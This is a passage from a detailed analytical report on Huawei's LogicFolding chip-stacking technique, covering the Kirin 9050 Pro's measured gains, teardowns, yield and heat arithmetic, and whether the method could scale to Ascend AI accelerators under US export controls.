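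SemiAnalysis makes a more modest argument that is harder to dismiss. STEEL Team and colleagues write that the controls "changed China's optimization problem rather than ending it", by making progress costlier without stopping it. Chinese chips can matter strategically while remaining inferior to TSMC's if they become good enough for phones, inference, networks and sensitive government work. The report adds that SMIC is licensing its best processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, so sanctions aimed at SMIC alone will become less effective. This doesn't contradict Lee, because other designers could gain access to SMIC-type wafers and still lack Huawei's ability to fold a circuit.

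Epoch AI similarly thinks the controls have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive, but haven't stopped it. The analysts differ mainly in the standard they apply. Any better Ascend will help a Chinese lab that can't buy Nvidia's best chips, even if Nvidia's lead grows. But a government that wants to keep China's total computing power far below America's will care about the ratio between the two, which LogicFolding hasn't changed so far.

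Policy researchers disagreed about US export controls before Huawei's announcement, and each side can use LogicFolding to support its case. *Backfire* (Balbontin, 2025), published in October 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that US pressure had made Huawei more innovative and had hurt American companies. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued on ChinaTalk that Huawei couldn't catch up with Nvidia and that there were signs the controls were working.

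Others agreed that China was finding ways round the controls but wanted to tighten them. In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) warned in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred DUV machines could print millions of high-end logic dies that year, and urged the US and its allies to restrict purchases and upgrades of such machines. Their recommendation would still apply if LogicFolding succeeded, and might become more urgent, because each layer of a folded chip still has to go through lithography. Packaging is harder to control once the technology has been licensed. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, pointed out that the Chinese packaging company Tongfu has held a permanent licence to AMD technology since 2016, nine years before the US introduced controls on chip packaging.

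### The questions that divide them

Huawei's launch of the Kirin 9050 Pro in September showed that it could put a folded chip into a commercial product, which had earlier been in doubt. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) treated the chip as the first commercial test of the Tau Scaling Law, but the gains it reported were Huawei's own figures. Analysts still disagree on six questions.

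1. Are the phone chip's gains real, and how much of them comes from folding? Ng's request for a practical test applies here, as do SemiAnalysis's objections to the way Huawei counts density.

2. Will the gains carry over to large AI chips? Yang thinks folding with many layers could change AI computing, while ICwise and Hutcheson point to heat, and to yield or cost.

3. How far can fast connections make up for slow chips? Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that stacking and clustering already bring its computing performance close to the best. Epoch AI accepts that large systems could narrow the gap, but not that they remove the need for better chips.

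4. Will Huawei keep to its dates, and what will Nvidia be selling by then? Epoch AI's conclusion depends on this more than on any doubt about the technique.

5. How many chips can China make? Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, leaving the weakness of each chip as a growing part of the problem.

6. Can China get the tools? Yang says that machines for bonding single dies to wafers are under strict controls, whereas Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. Chinese design-software companies have embraced Huawei's law, but analysts doubt that they can easily break American dominance of their field, as Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, reported.

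## How LogicFolding works and what the first phone chip shows

Folded chips have been on sale since September, and testers outside Huawei have now cut one open and benchmarked it. They confirm that the Kirin 9050 Pro is a stack of two bonded dies and that its processor cores use much less power than those of the last flagship. But they found mostly memory and input/output circuits on the lower die, so the chip stacks less logic on logic than the name LogicFolding suggests. Huawei is still the only source for most figures about the folding itself, such as how much it shortens the wires.

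### Why shorter wires make a chip faster

A processor keeps its intermediate results in registers, which are rows of small circuits that hold one bit each. Between one register and the next lie logic gates, which calculate. At every tick of the clock the registers take in new values, and the gates then have until the next tick to work out what comes after. For every path between two registers, therefore:

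**clock period ≥ register delay + gate delays + wire delays + margin for clock skew**

The slowest path between registers is called the critical path, and it limits the speed of every circuit on the same clock. The performance core of the Kirin 9030 Pro, Huawei's last flagship chip with a flat layout, runs at 2.75 GHz, so its critical path can take at most 364 picoseconds. To reach the new chip's 3.1 GHz, Huawei's designers had to get every path below 323 picoseconds. Speeding up only the slowest path wouldn't have helped much, because the next slowest would then have set the limit.

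Much of that time goes on wires, because a wire must take on charge before the voltage at its far end can change. The delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length, so engineers break up long wires with buffers, small amplifiers that each drive a short segment. The delay then grows only in proportion to the length, but each buffer adds a little delay, uses power and takes up room, which pushes other gates further apart. He Tingbo writes that even the short local wires now add several times as much delay as the transistor's own switching.

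If designers cut a square block in half and stack the two halves, the block takes up half the area, each side shrinks to 71% of its old length, and a typical horizontal wire becomes about 29% shorter. Huawei reports a reduction of about 30% for a "representative" core, which matches what geometry predicts for a complete fold. Shortening a wire by 30% cuts its delay by about half if it has no buffers, or by about 30% if it does. Some buffers also become unnecessary. The clock wires shrink too, and Huawei reports that the same core needs less than half as many clock buffers and has 25% less clock skew.

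He Tingbo's condition for adding a layer also applies to folding each path. The fold must save more time than the vertical connections add. The two dies in the Kirin face each other, so a signal crossing between them passes up through the metal layers of one die and down through those of the other. For two neighbouring gates, this detour would be longer than the wire it replaced, so folding saves time only on longer connections. Huawei says it folded only selected critical paths in this first chip.

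### How fine the bonds must be

The spacing of the bonds decides how many paths meet this condition. Huawei compares the bond pitch, the distance from the centre of one copper pad to the next, with the pitch of the wires in the top metal layer. It calls the result the gear ratio:

**gear ratio = bond pitch / top-metal pitch = 1.5 μm / 0.72 μm ≈ 2.1**

If the pads are much further apart than the wires, signals have to run sideways on both dies to get to and from a free pad, which adds back some of the wire length that folding saved. He Tingbo says the ratio of pad spacing to wire spacing should be at most about 3 in practice and ideally about 1, where a wire could go more or less straight across. The manufacturer also has to align the two wafers to within half a micrometre.

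Xu Songyu, who manages phone chips at Huawei's semiconductor business, repeated the two pitches at an October briefing. He said the chip has more than 50 million bonds, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* (roughly, "The first mass-produced Tau Law chip: what can Huawei's flagship phones do with it?"). That number is plausible, because a square grid with a 1.5 μm pitch has about 444,000 pads per square millimetre, or about 54 million across the 120.65 mm² that outside analysts measured for each die. Only a little over 5 million of the bonds carry signals. The rest presumably carry power or just hold the dies together.

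The gear ratio is a poor measure for comparing chips, because a manufacturer can improve it by making the top wires coarser. STEEL Team and colleagues measured the two top metal layers of the flat Kirin 9030 at pitches of 1.92 and 4.6 μm. Huawei's bonds would have a gear ratio of 0.8 against the finer layer, which looks much better, although the bonds would be no closer together. The measurements also suggest that Huawei and SMIC had to change the wiring for the folded chip, since the flat one had no layer with a pitch near 0.72 μm.

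With coarse bonds, designers have to decide by hand which complete blocks go on which die. AMD's V-Cache, for example, puts a die of extra cache memory above or below the processor die. AMD's MI350X, an AI chip, stacks its compute dies on base dies that hold cache, external links and the network between blocks. He Tingbo argues in her July revision, which ZeR0 translated, that fine bonds replace this choice between a few layouts with a nearly continuous range of options. Design software could then treat the two dies as a single surface and place each small group of transistors individually.

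Building the second layer of transistors directly on top of the first gives even finer connections than bonding two finished wafers, but the heat needed to make the upper layer damages the lower one. He Tingbo therefore chose wafer bonding as the method Huawei could sell now.

### Huawei's measurements

Huawei compared the new chip with the Kirin 9030 Pro, which it says was made on the same process node. The July revision added test conditions for the two most important results, according to ZeR0 and Deng's *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (2026).

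| Measurement | Change from the Kirin 9030 Pro | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Top clock speed, performance core | 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, up 12.7% | 1.1 V, room temperature |
| Power, performance core | down 41% | equal performance, 0.9 V, 25°C |
| Clock speed of SRAM (on-chip memory) | up more than 40% | not stated |
| Wire length | down about 30% | one representative core |
| Area of the chip-wide data path | down 55% | not stated |

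The gains in speed and power are alternatives, so a phone cannot have both in full at the same moment.

Most of the power saving comes from the lower voltage. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 1.1 to 0.9 V cuts it by about a third ((0.9/1.1)² ≈ 0.67). To reach 41%, something else must have cut the remaining power by another 12% (0.67 × 0.88 ≈ 0.59). Shorter wires and fewer buffers could have done this by leaving less capacitance to charge. For example, if wires made up 40% of the capacitance, shortening them by 30% would save 12%. A core that did more work per clock cycle could also have done it, since it would need fewer cycles for the same performance.

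Folding probably also accounts for some of the drop in voltage, since the time it saves on wires makes up for slower transistors.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the core's power use at full speed. Switching power also rises in proportion to clock speed, so at 1.1 V and 3.1 GHz the new core would use 0.88 × 1.13 ≈ 0.99 times as much power as the old one. According to techsoda, the new core has 62.5% of the old one's area, so each square millimetre would have to shed almost 60% more heat. At equal performance, Huawei reports 5.6% less heat per square millimetre.

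Huawei has described the 41% in two conflicting ways. In May He Tingbo called it an improvement in power efficiency, which would mean 29% less power for the same work (1/1.41 ≈ 0.71). In July she changed it to a 41% cut in power, which is a 69% improvement in efficiency. Huawei's latest description of the chip, from 10 November, again calls it an efficiency improvement, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) (roughly, "Huawei explains the Kirin 9050 series"). The July version is probably right because it fits the other numbers. Using 59% of the power on 62.5% of the area gives the 5.6% fall in power density.

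The clock speed is easier to interpret. In the two years before the new chip, Huawei raised the speed of its performance cores by only 0.15 GHz, from 2.6 to 2.75 GHz. It has now added 0.35 GHz, or 12.7%, in a single year. But shorter wires may not account for all of that gain. He Tingbo writes that adjusting the clock's timing after manufacture contributed more than 5% to performance on its own. If that 5% is part of the 12.7%, everything else accounts for about 7%. Designers can make the same adjustment on a flat chip, although a folded chip needs it more.

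SRAM speed rose by 40%, but the chip's top clock speed rose by only a third as much. SRAM stores bits in a grid, and long lines across the grid select a row and carry its contents out, so shortening these lines has a large effect. The processor's clock speed is limited by its slowest path, which may lie outside the SRAM.

### What the teardowns found

Kurnal Insights, which analyses chips, published photographs of the two dies on 30 September. Both measure 11.13 by 10.84 mm, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026; roughly, "First die photographs of Huawei's first Tau Law chip"). Geekerwan, a Chinese channel that tests hardware, had a laboratory slice the chip open and rebuilt its interior as a 3D model. As Bùi describes the result in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the upper die does the computing, and copper-to-copper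 bonds join it to a lower die with cache, external links and clock generators.

Huawei's design looks a lot like AMD's stacked cache. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, Downing (2026) asked how much logic Huawei had stacked, given that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output. IT之家 reported that all the core logic is on one die and the memory is on the other.

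Bùi's account is more favourable to Huawei. Each major block is spread across both dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the execution units, which do the calculating, are on the upper die. The L1 and L2 caches, the small memories the core uses most often, lie directly beneath the circuits that load and store data. The graphics unit, AI unit, image processor and modem follow the same pattern. Xu said at the briefing that the connection between a core and these two caches is a typical critical path, so it is a sensible place to fold.

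It is also a harder place than the one AMD chose. V-Cache adds to the L3 cache, which a core checks only after failing to find data in L1 and L2. A core reads its L1 cache constantly and needs the data within a few clock cycles, so a slow connection between the dies would delay nearly everything it does. Huawei has therefore gone further than V-Cache, but not as far as He Tingbo described. The teardowns mostly show logic on top of memory, rather than logic gates spread freely over two layers.

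An Ascend chip could use this arrangement, since moving memory to a lower die would leave more room for arithmetic units on the upper one. But AMD's MI350X already has compute dies above cache. Peak performance would increase more with two full layers of arithmetic units, which the phone chip does not have.

Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vertical wires passing through the lower die's silicon. They supply the lower die with power and signals, and some continue to the upper die. The clearance around them takes up about 8% of the lower die's usable area. This is a modest loss, and the lower die matters less for speed than the upper one.

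Geekerwan also concluded that SMIC makes the upper die on N+3, its best process, and the lower one on the older N+2. An analyst who posts as Taog_1575 reached the same view from Kurnal's photographs. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this, and it is hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement that the new chip and the old one share a process node. If it is right, Huawei got its gains with half the silicon coming from an older process, which makes it even less likely that better lithography explains them. Mixing processes isn't new to the industry, since AMD's MI450X combines dies from two TSMC processes, although 快科技's *麒麟9050 Pro拆开后完整展示韬定律* (2026) (roughly, "The opened Kirin 9050 Pro shows the Tau Law in full") called it an industry first.

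Downing's article was about a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm, the largest American designer of phone chips, will license the patents behind LogicFolding. The deal suggests that the patents have some value to a competitor, but it is weak evidence that the method works well, because companies also buy licences to avoid lawsuits.

### How the phones perform

Geekerwan tested the chip in September in the folding Mate XT 2. The scores below are from Geekbench 7, a standard test of processor speed, as published in 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026; roughly, "How does the Tau Law perform? A full test of the Kirin 9050").

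| Chip | Year | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| **Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro** | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Huawei Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

In Geekbench 7, the new chip beats its predecessor by 14% on one core and 20% on all cores. These results suggest a substantial gain, but less than the 25% increase in processor performance that Huawei claims. The scores may be too low, because Geekbench 7 had no version adapted to Huawei's operating system, which held down the clock speed of the faster cores during the test, and because a thin folding phone is hard to cool. 快科技 estimated that the chip's real performance was 10% to 15% higher.

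Geekerwan's power measurement is the best outside evidence for folding. At the same clock speed, the processor used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's, although its core design had changed little and SMIC had no new process generation. This clearly supports Huawei's claim of a large saving but doesn't confirm the 41% figure, which is for a single core at equal performance. The drop in voltage alone would account for a cut of roughly 30%.

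The AI unit reached 67.7 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 29 trillion for the old chip. In games, the phone ran about as smoothly as one with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and used less power.

At launch, Huawei claimed gains of 24% in single-core performance and 52% in multi-core performance (TrendForce, 2026). It was comparing the Mate XT 2 with its previous folding phone, whose Kirin 9020 is a generation older than the 9030 Pro, so the gains include the benefit of SMIC's move from N+2 to N+3 as well as any from LogicFolding.

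How much of the improvement comes from folding is still unknown. 雷峰网 attributed Huawei's figures to folding together with a new architecture and other optimisations. Separating their effects would require testing flat and folded versions of the same core at the same voltage, and only Huawei can make both. Outsiders also can't check the figures for wire length, clock buffers and skew from benchmarks or photographs of a finished chip. These figures are plausible, and the one for wire length is consistent with the geometry, but Huawei is their only source.

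The chip is still well behind the best. The research firm Bernstein estimated that the chip narrowed Apple's lead in phone chips from about four years to three, according to IT之家. The multi-core scores fit that estimate, since the Kirin is slightly ahead of Apple's 2023 chip, but on a single core it is a third slower than that chip. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the fastest core in Apple's M1, from 2020, did integer calculations 57% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro's. Raising the Kirin core's clock speed by 13% would still leave the M1 about 39% ahead.

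The gap in efficiency is larger. The old Kirin's performance core drew 4.5 W, while one of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more work on 1 W. Even with the full 41% saving, Huawei's core would need about 2.7 W to match the old performance, so Apple's would still do about three times as much work with the same energy. Folding has improved Huawei's chip about as much as a good new process generation would, but its rivals are several generations ahead.

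None of these tests shows how long a battery lasts or how well the chip keeps its speed over an hour of heavy use. After the October briefing, 雷峰网 wrote that temperatures under different loads, local hot spots and sustained performance still needed testing.

### Yield and volume

Huawei sells the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones, although Yu Chengdong, the head of its consumer business, has said more models will get folded chips. IT之家 suggested that a low yield of finished stacks might explain the restriction. Huawei might equally be reserving its best chip for customers who pay more. Xu gave no yield figure at the briefing but said Huawei would work with its partners to raise the yield, which suggests it is still lower than Huawei wants.

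He Tingbo's May paper gives a yield of about 100% "with smart redundancy", meaning spare connections that can replace faulty ones. She lists this among the requirements for the bonding process, so it is probably not the share of whole chips that work. She also gives a failure rate below 100 per million for the vertical wires through the silicon, and says that 99.9% of failures can be repaired. A chip with 80,000 of these wires could have up to eight faulty ones on average. At that rate, hardly any chip would work without spares, but with repair more than 99% would have no faulty wires left. The stack could still fail for other reasons.

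Defects in the dies can ruin a larger share of stacked chips than of flat ones. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 79% of dies the size of the new Kirin's would work, compared with 76% of dies the size of the flat Kirin 9030, which is about 140 mm². But a stack needs two good dies, and Huawei bonds whole wafers, so it can't choose which dies to pair. Only 62% of stacks would have two good dies, before any faults in bonding. Spare rows in the memory could raise this figure by letting the manufacturer repair some defects on the lower die.

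On these assumptions, SMIC would have to process about 390 mm² of silicon for each working folded chip and 185 mm² for each flat one. If the lower die comes from the older N+2 process, only half of the 390 mm² would use N+3 capacity, so the folded Kirin would need hardly more of SMIC's best silicon than the flat chip did.

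## Whether LogicFolding can be applied to large AI chips

The folded Kirin draws roughly 10 W, and each of its dies is about a seventh the size of the largest die a lithography machine can print. An Ascend accelerator draws hundreds of watts and has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each. Some difficulties of folding grow with the die's area, others grow with its power, and a few hardly change. A folded Ascend looks feasible if Huawei keeps the dies fairly small and most of the heat on one layer. Two full layers of arithmetic units, both running at full load, would be much harder, and neither Huawei nor AMD has put such a design in a product.

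### Defects on large dies

Epoch AI illustrates the yield problem with the Kirin 9020, an older flat phone chip of 137 mm². It assumes that 70% of these dies work, since the true figure isn't public, and calculates what the same density of defects would do to a larger die:

**Y = e^(−D × A)**

A yield of 70% at 137 mm² means D is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. A stack needs two good dies, so its yield is Y². Epoch AI gives only the smallest and largest sizes in the table below. The figures for the two sizes in between are calculated from the same assumed yield and are not measurements of any Huawei chip.

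| Area of each die | One flat die works | Both dies in a stack work |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 70% | 49% |
| 200 mm² | 59% | 35% |
| 400 mm² (about the size of the Ascend 950's) | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² (near the printing limit) | 12% | 1.6% |

Huawei has already moved away from dies as large as those in the bottom row, where folding looks hopeless, so the 400 mm² row is a fairer test. The 12% yield there is still very poor for an expensive chip.

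A stack of two 200 mm² dies has the same yield as one flat 400 mm² die, because only the total area of silicon matters. Huawei could therefore fold an existing circuit into half the footprint without losing more chips to defects, apart from any bonding faults. But the main attraction for an AI chip is using the second layer to double the amount of circuitry, and that lowers the yield.

Huawei can also double the circuitry by putting two tested dies side by side, as it does in the Ascend 950. On the same assumptions, SMIC would have to process about 2,270 mm² of silicon for each working pair of 400 mm² dies, and 6,420 mm² for a working stack with the same amount of logic.

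AI chips tolerate defects better than this, because they consist largely of identical cores. A designer can include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones. Each compute die in AMD's MI350X has 36 cores, of which AMD uses 32. Suppose that a 400 mm² die has 25 cores of 12 mm² each, that the product needs 23 of them, and that any defect in the remaining 100 mm² ruins the die. The yield of a flat die then rises from 35% to 74%. The yield of a stack rises from 12% to 48%, even if a defect on either layer disables a whole core. The stack would need about one and a half times as much silicon as two tested dies side by side, instead of almost three times.

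Reducing defects in the manufacturing process would also raise the yield. Without spare cores, a stack of 400 mm² dies would reach a 50% yield if the defect density D fell to about 0.09, a third of the assumed value. Epoch AI expects making phone chips to help with the bonding in particular, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, which gives its partners a lot of practice.

Huawei's figure of about 100% seems to be the bonding yield. Spare connections can't repair defective transistors, so even perfect bonding would leave the yields in the table unchanged.

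Bonding also gets harder on a larger die. At the Kirin's spacing, a 400 mm² stack would have about 180 million bonds, more than three times as many as the phone chip. Spare connections can replace isolated faulty ones. But a dust particle holds the two surfaces apart over an area much larger than itself, so it can break a connection and its spares together.

### Bonding whole wafers or single dies

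A manufacturer can avoid much of the loss by testing the dies before bonding them. In die-to-wafer bonding, it cuts up one wafer, discards the dies that fail, and bonds the good ones only to good sites on a second wafer. If bonding never failed, this would reduce the silicon needed for a working stack of two 400 mm² dies from 6,420 mm² to 2,270 mm², the same as for two dies side by side.

Huawei's method, wafer-to-wafer bonding, doesn't let the manufacturer pick out good dies and pair them with each other. A machine presses two whole wafers together, so each die is bonded to whichever die lies opposite. If 35% of the dies on each wafer work, almost two-thirds of the good ones are bonded to a bad one. The manufacturer could test the wafers first and pair those whose bad dies happen to line up, but defects fall mostly at random, so this would save few stacks.

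Wafer-to-wafer bonding makes very fine bonds easier because the machine aligns hundreds of dies in one step and avoids the dust created by sawing the wafer beforehand. LogicFolding needs fine bonds to split a circuit without adding long detours to the wiring. Access to machines may also have influenced Huawei's choice, although analysts disagree about which ones China can buy.

Testing dies before bonding is also less useful for a folded circuit than for an ordinary stack. If a critical path starts on one die and ends on the other, neither die can run it alone. Test circuits can still find broken transistors on each die, but they can't measure how fast the complete path will be. A stack with whole cores on each die, or with arithmetic on one and cache on the other, is much easier to test in advance. It also needs fewer connections between the dies, so the coarser bonds of the die-to-wafer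 method would be enough.

He Tingbo says in her May paper that Ascend chips before 2030 will use stacking with solder bumps and with hybrid bonds at ordinary spacing. Neither method requires splitting a circuit, so Huawei could learn to stack parts of an Ascend chip before it tries to apply LogicFolding to one.

### Heat in the phone chip

Stacking puts more transistors under each square millimetre of surface, and heat from the lower layer has to pass through the upper one. He Tingbo argues in her September paper that shorter wires, and the lower voltage they allow, reduce the amount of heat generated.

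He Tingbo measured large power savings at equal performance, including 58% for the graphics unit. But temperature depends on how much heat leaves through each square millimetre, and folding also shrinks the area. The table includes the chip's digital signal processor (DSP), which handles data such as sound and radio signals.

| Block | Power for the same work | Footprint | Power per mm² of footprint |
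|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit | down 66% | up about 26% (implied by the other two figures) | down 73% |
| Performance core | down 41% | down 37.5% | down 5.6% |
| DSP | down 25% | down 40% | up 24% |

The performance core's smaller area offset nearly all of its power saving, so its heat per square millimetre barely fell. The result also depends on the test. Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed*, reports that the core saved only 23% on Geekbench 6, an earlier version of the benchmark that testers used on the new phones. With the same reduction in area, that would mean about 23% more heat per square millimetre (0.77/0.625 ≈ 1.23).

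The folded DSP did produce more heat per unit area, but Huawei says it has fixed this in the design for the 2027 Kirin, which uses 47% less power than the flat version and has a lower power density. Designers can evidently control power density, but only by giving up some of the space that folding saves.

The AI unit is the most relevant block for Ascend, and its 66% energy saving comes mostly from lower voltage. At the old chip's top speed of 29 trillion operations a second (29 TOPS), the new unit runs at 0.55 V instead of 0.85 V, which alone cuts the energy per operation to 42% of its old value ((0.55/0.85)² ≈ 0.42). Getting down to 34% requires a further saving of about 19% (0.42 × 0.81 ≈ 0.34). Shorter wires could account for most of that. He Tingbo reported in her September paper that wires in a typical core became about 20% shorter. If moving data takes 80% of the energy, as she claims,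 this would save about 16%.

The AI unit can run at such a low voltage because its clock is 63% slower. To do the same work, it needs about 2.7 times as many arithmetic units (1/0.37). According to He Tingbo, Huawei used the space gained by folding for these extra arithmetic units. Zhou reports that the design went from one large core and two small ones to four large cores. If the AI unit fills both layers of its footprint, it has about two and a half times as much silicon as before. A flat chip could save power in much the same way if Huawei gave it that much more silicon, but it would have a larger footprint and longer wires.

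### Heat when every unit is busy

He Tingbo measured these savings with the new chip running at the old chip's performance. Owners of AI accelerators want them to work near full speed around the clock, so the folded AI unit's power use at its maximum of 70 TOPS would be more useful to know. She doesn't give that figure, but her other results allow a rough estimate.

Zhou gives the voltage at 70 TOPS as 0.7 V. If the saving from shorter wires and other changes stays at 19%, each operation would use about 55% as much energy as in the old unit (0.81 × (0.7/0.85)² ≈ 0.55). The unit does 2.4 times as many operations, so it would use about a third more power. Because its footprint is 26% larger, it would produce only about 6% more heat per square millimetre than the old unit at full speed. This is a much better result for Huawei than the increase of almost 60% estimated in the same way for the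 performance core.

If an Ascend behaved the same way, Huawei could add a second full layer of arithmetic units and lower the voltage from 0.85 to 0.7 V, which would slow the clock by about 11%. The chip would do 1.8 times as much work with about the same power and footprint. But the whole gain depends on being able to lower the voltage. If the Ascend's arithmetic units already run close to 0.7 V, a second layer at the same speed would raise the heat by about 60%, even after the saving from shorter wires.

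Shorter wires may also help an Ascend less than they help a phone chip. A matrix unit, the part of an AI chip that does most of the arithmetic, is a regular grid in which many values travel only to the next cell. A path through the bond can be longer than a direct connection between neighbouring cells, so folding the grid itself would gain little. Folding is better suited to shortening the longer wires between the grid and its memory.

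The Kirin's designers also dealt with heat in a way that Ascend's can't easily copy. They avoided folding high-power circuits and, according to 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026) (roughly, "3D stacking won't burn: Huawei's Tau Law answers the heat argument with measurements"), put the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily. This works in a phone because many blocks are idle or lightly used at any moment, so a hot block can have cool neighbours. An accelerator's matrix units take up much of the die, and during training most of them are busy at once.

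An accelerator is larger than a phone chip, so the two differ less in heat per unit of area than in total power. The Kirin produces about 8 W per square centimetre of its footprint. An accelerator drawing 600 W across two 400 mm² dies, for example, would produce 75 W per square centimetre. That is about nine times as much, although its total power would be 60 times the Kirin's 10 W. A data centre can also use liquid cooling, while a phone has to lose its heat through its case.

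How much hotter the far layer gets can be estimated from the simplest formula for the flow of heat:

**temperature rise = heat flow per area × thickness / thermal conductivity**

Silicon conducts heat well, so even the full 75 W per square centimetre would warm a 50-micrometre layer by less than 1°C. The obstacle is the metal wiring and insulation between the two layers of transistors. If this is 20 micrometres thick and has a thermal conductivity of 2 watts per metre per degree, the same heat flow would add 7.5°C. At a spot producing five times the average heat, the rise could approach 40°C, though heat spreading sideways would reduce it. These values are assumed, but the results support He Tingbo's argument that hot spots matter more than the average. They also show why it would be risky to put one busy matrix unit directly above another.

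The heat from both layers then has to leave through the same surface. If the total heat doubles, so does the temperature difference between that surface and the coolant, unless the cooling improves. In a review of thermal design for chips, Zhou Junnian, Zhou Feng and Yue Shengying (2026) describe heat as a key limit on performance and reliability as chips become three-dimensional. They discuss remedies such as cutting tiny channels into the chip for liquid coolant.

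*Synergistic thermal management of heterogeneous 2.5D integration* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with cooling channels for AI computing, but its dies lie side by side, so each can be cooled through its own surface. In a folded chip, channels between the layers would push the transistors apart and take up space that the vertical connections need. Channels in the outer surface would avoid this, but heat from the layer farther from them would still have to cross the wiring.

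Huawei's plan to put memory directly on the logic would make heat harder to manage. Memory dies lose their stored charge faster when they are hot and need refreshing more often, so they tolerate less heat than logic. Memory on the cooled side would also sit between the logic and the coolant.

### Power supply, warping and mismatched wafers

Power usually enters a chip from the package below, and heat leaves through a cooler on top. A busy layer next to the cooler therefore has to draw its current through the other die, while one next to the package has to release its heat through the other die. With two busy layers, Huawei would face both problems.

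The currents are large because the voltage is low. A 10 W phone chip at 0.9 V draws 11 amperes, while a 600 W accelerator at 0.7 V draws almost 860. The accelerator draws about 12 times as much current per square millimetre of footprint. The Kirin's vertical wires already take up about 8% of the usable area of its lower die, so 12 times as many would fill nearly all of that area. Many of the Kirin's wires can probably carry more current than they do, and Huawei could make thicker ones, but an Ascend would clearly need a different arrangement. Lowering the voltage to control heat also makes it harder to supply the chip with power, because the same power then requires more current.

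Huawei wants to deliver power through the back of the silicon, which would keep the power lines out of the way of the signal wires. Designers have to plan this together with the cooling, since both compete for the same surfaces. *Architecture, Design and Technology Co-optimization for 3D ICs with Advanced BSPDN* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats power supply and heat in stacked chips with backside power as a joint design problem.

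Warping gets worse as the die gets larger. Silicon, copper and the package beneath them expand by different amounts when they heat up, which bends the stack. For a given curvature, the gap at the middle grows with the square of the die's length. A 400 mm² die is about 20 mm across, compared with 11 mm for the Kirin's, so it would bow more than three times as far. Repeated heating and cooling as an accelerator's workload changes would also strain the bonds.

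Epoch AI lists alignment among the problems that get worse with larger layers, but layer size probably matters less when Huawei bonds whole wafers, because the machine has to align two wafers of the same size whether they hold phone chips or accelerators. Huawei's experience with the Kirin should therefore carry over to accelerators. According to TrendForce, test silicon for the 2027 Kirin already has bonds 1 micrometre apart, compared with 1.5 in the current chip, and Huawei wants to reach 0.72 within three years.

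Differences between wafers are another problem that depends only partly on chip size. Futurum lists process problems between wafers among the risks of Huawei's approach. When both layers share a clock, the slower one limits the chip's speed. If wafer speeds vary with a standard deviation of 5%, the slower of two randomly chosen wafers will on average be 2.8% slower than a typical one. That loss is small compared with the gains Huawei reports, and a manufacturer can reduce it by measuring the wafers and pairing those of similar speed.

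Timing is harder to manage when a circuit is split between a fast wafer and a slow one, because a signal can arrive too early as well as too late. Designers of an AI chip could avoid much of this problem by keeping each core on one layer and giving each layer its own clock. But stacking complete cores this way would lose the shorter wires that LogicFolding is meant to provide.

### What AMD has already shown

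AMD already sells stacked accelerators, so some of the doubts about them are out of date. Its MI350X draws about 1,000 W and has eight compute dies on top of its base dies. This shows that a company can get the current through a base die, remove the heat and make such chips in volume. AMD uses several of the remedies that Huawei would need, including small compute dies and spare cores.

AMD's design works partly because it avoids the hardest problems. Most of the heat comes from the upper dies, which sit next to the cooler. Each die contains complete blocks, so AMD doesn't have to split a critical path between two dies. TSMC's transistors also produce less heat than SMIC's for the same work. AMD's success is therefore good evidence that Huawei could put an Ascend's arithmetic on top of its memory, but much weaker evidence that it could stack two layers of arithmetic.

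The Kirin already has a similar arrangement, so this seems the most likely design for a first folded Ascend, which Huawei plans for about 2030. If cache and external links took up, for example, 40% of a flat Ascend die, moving them to a lower die would make room for two-thirds more arithmetic units in the same footprint. Filling both layers with arithmetic units would add even more, but the chip would draw much more current and produce much more heat. SMIC could also make the lower die on its older N+2 process, as testers believe it does for the Kirin, so the extra layer wouldn't use the N+3 wafers that Huawei needs for its arithmetic units.

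## How much faster connections can make up for slower chips

Huawei can connect its chips faster without folding them. It already sells CloudMatrix 384, which puts 384 flat Ascend 910C chips on one network, and it plans to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips, before the end of 2026. Engineers can therefore already test Ren Zhengfei's claim that clustering brings Huawei close to the best computing performance. The results so far show a useful gain, but it is much smaller than the gap between the chips. In inference tests, CloudMatrix 384 did up to about 20% more work per unit of peak performance than Nvidia chips in similar benchmarks, while Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak 4-bit performance of an Ascend 950.

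### Unified Bus and Hi-ONE

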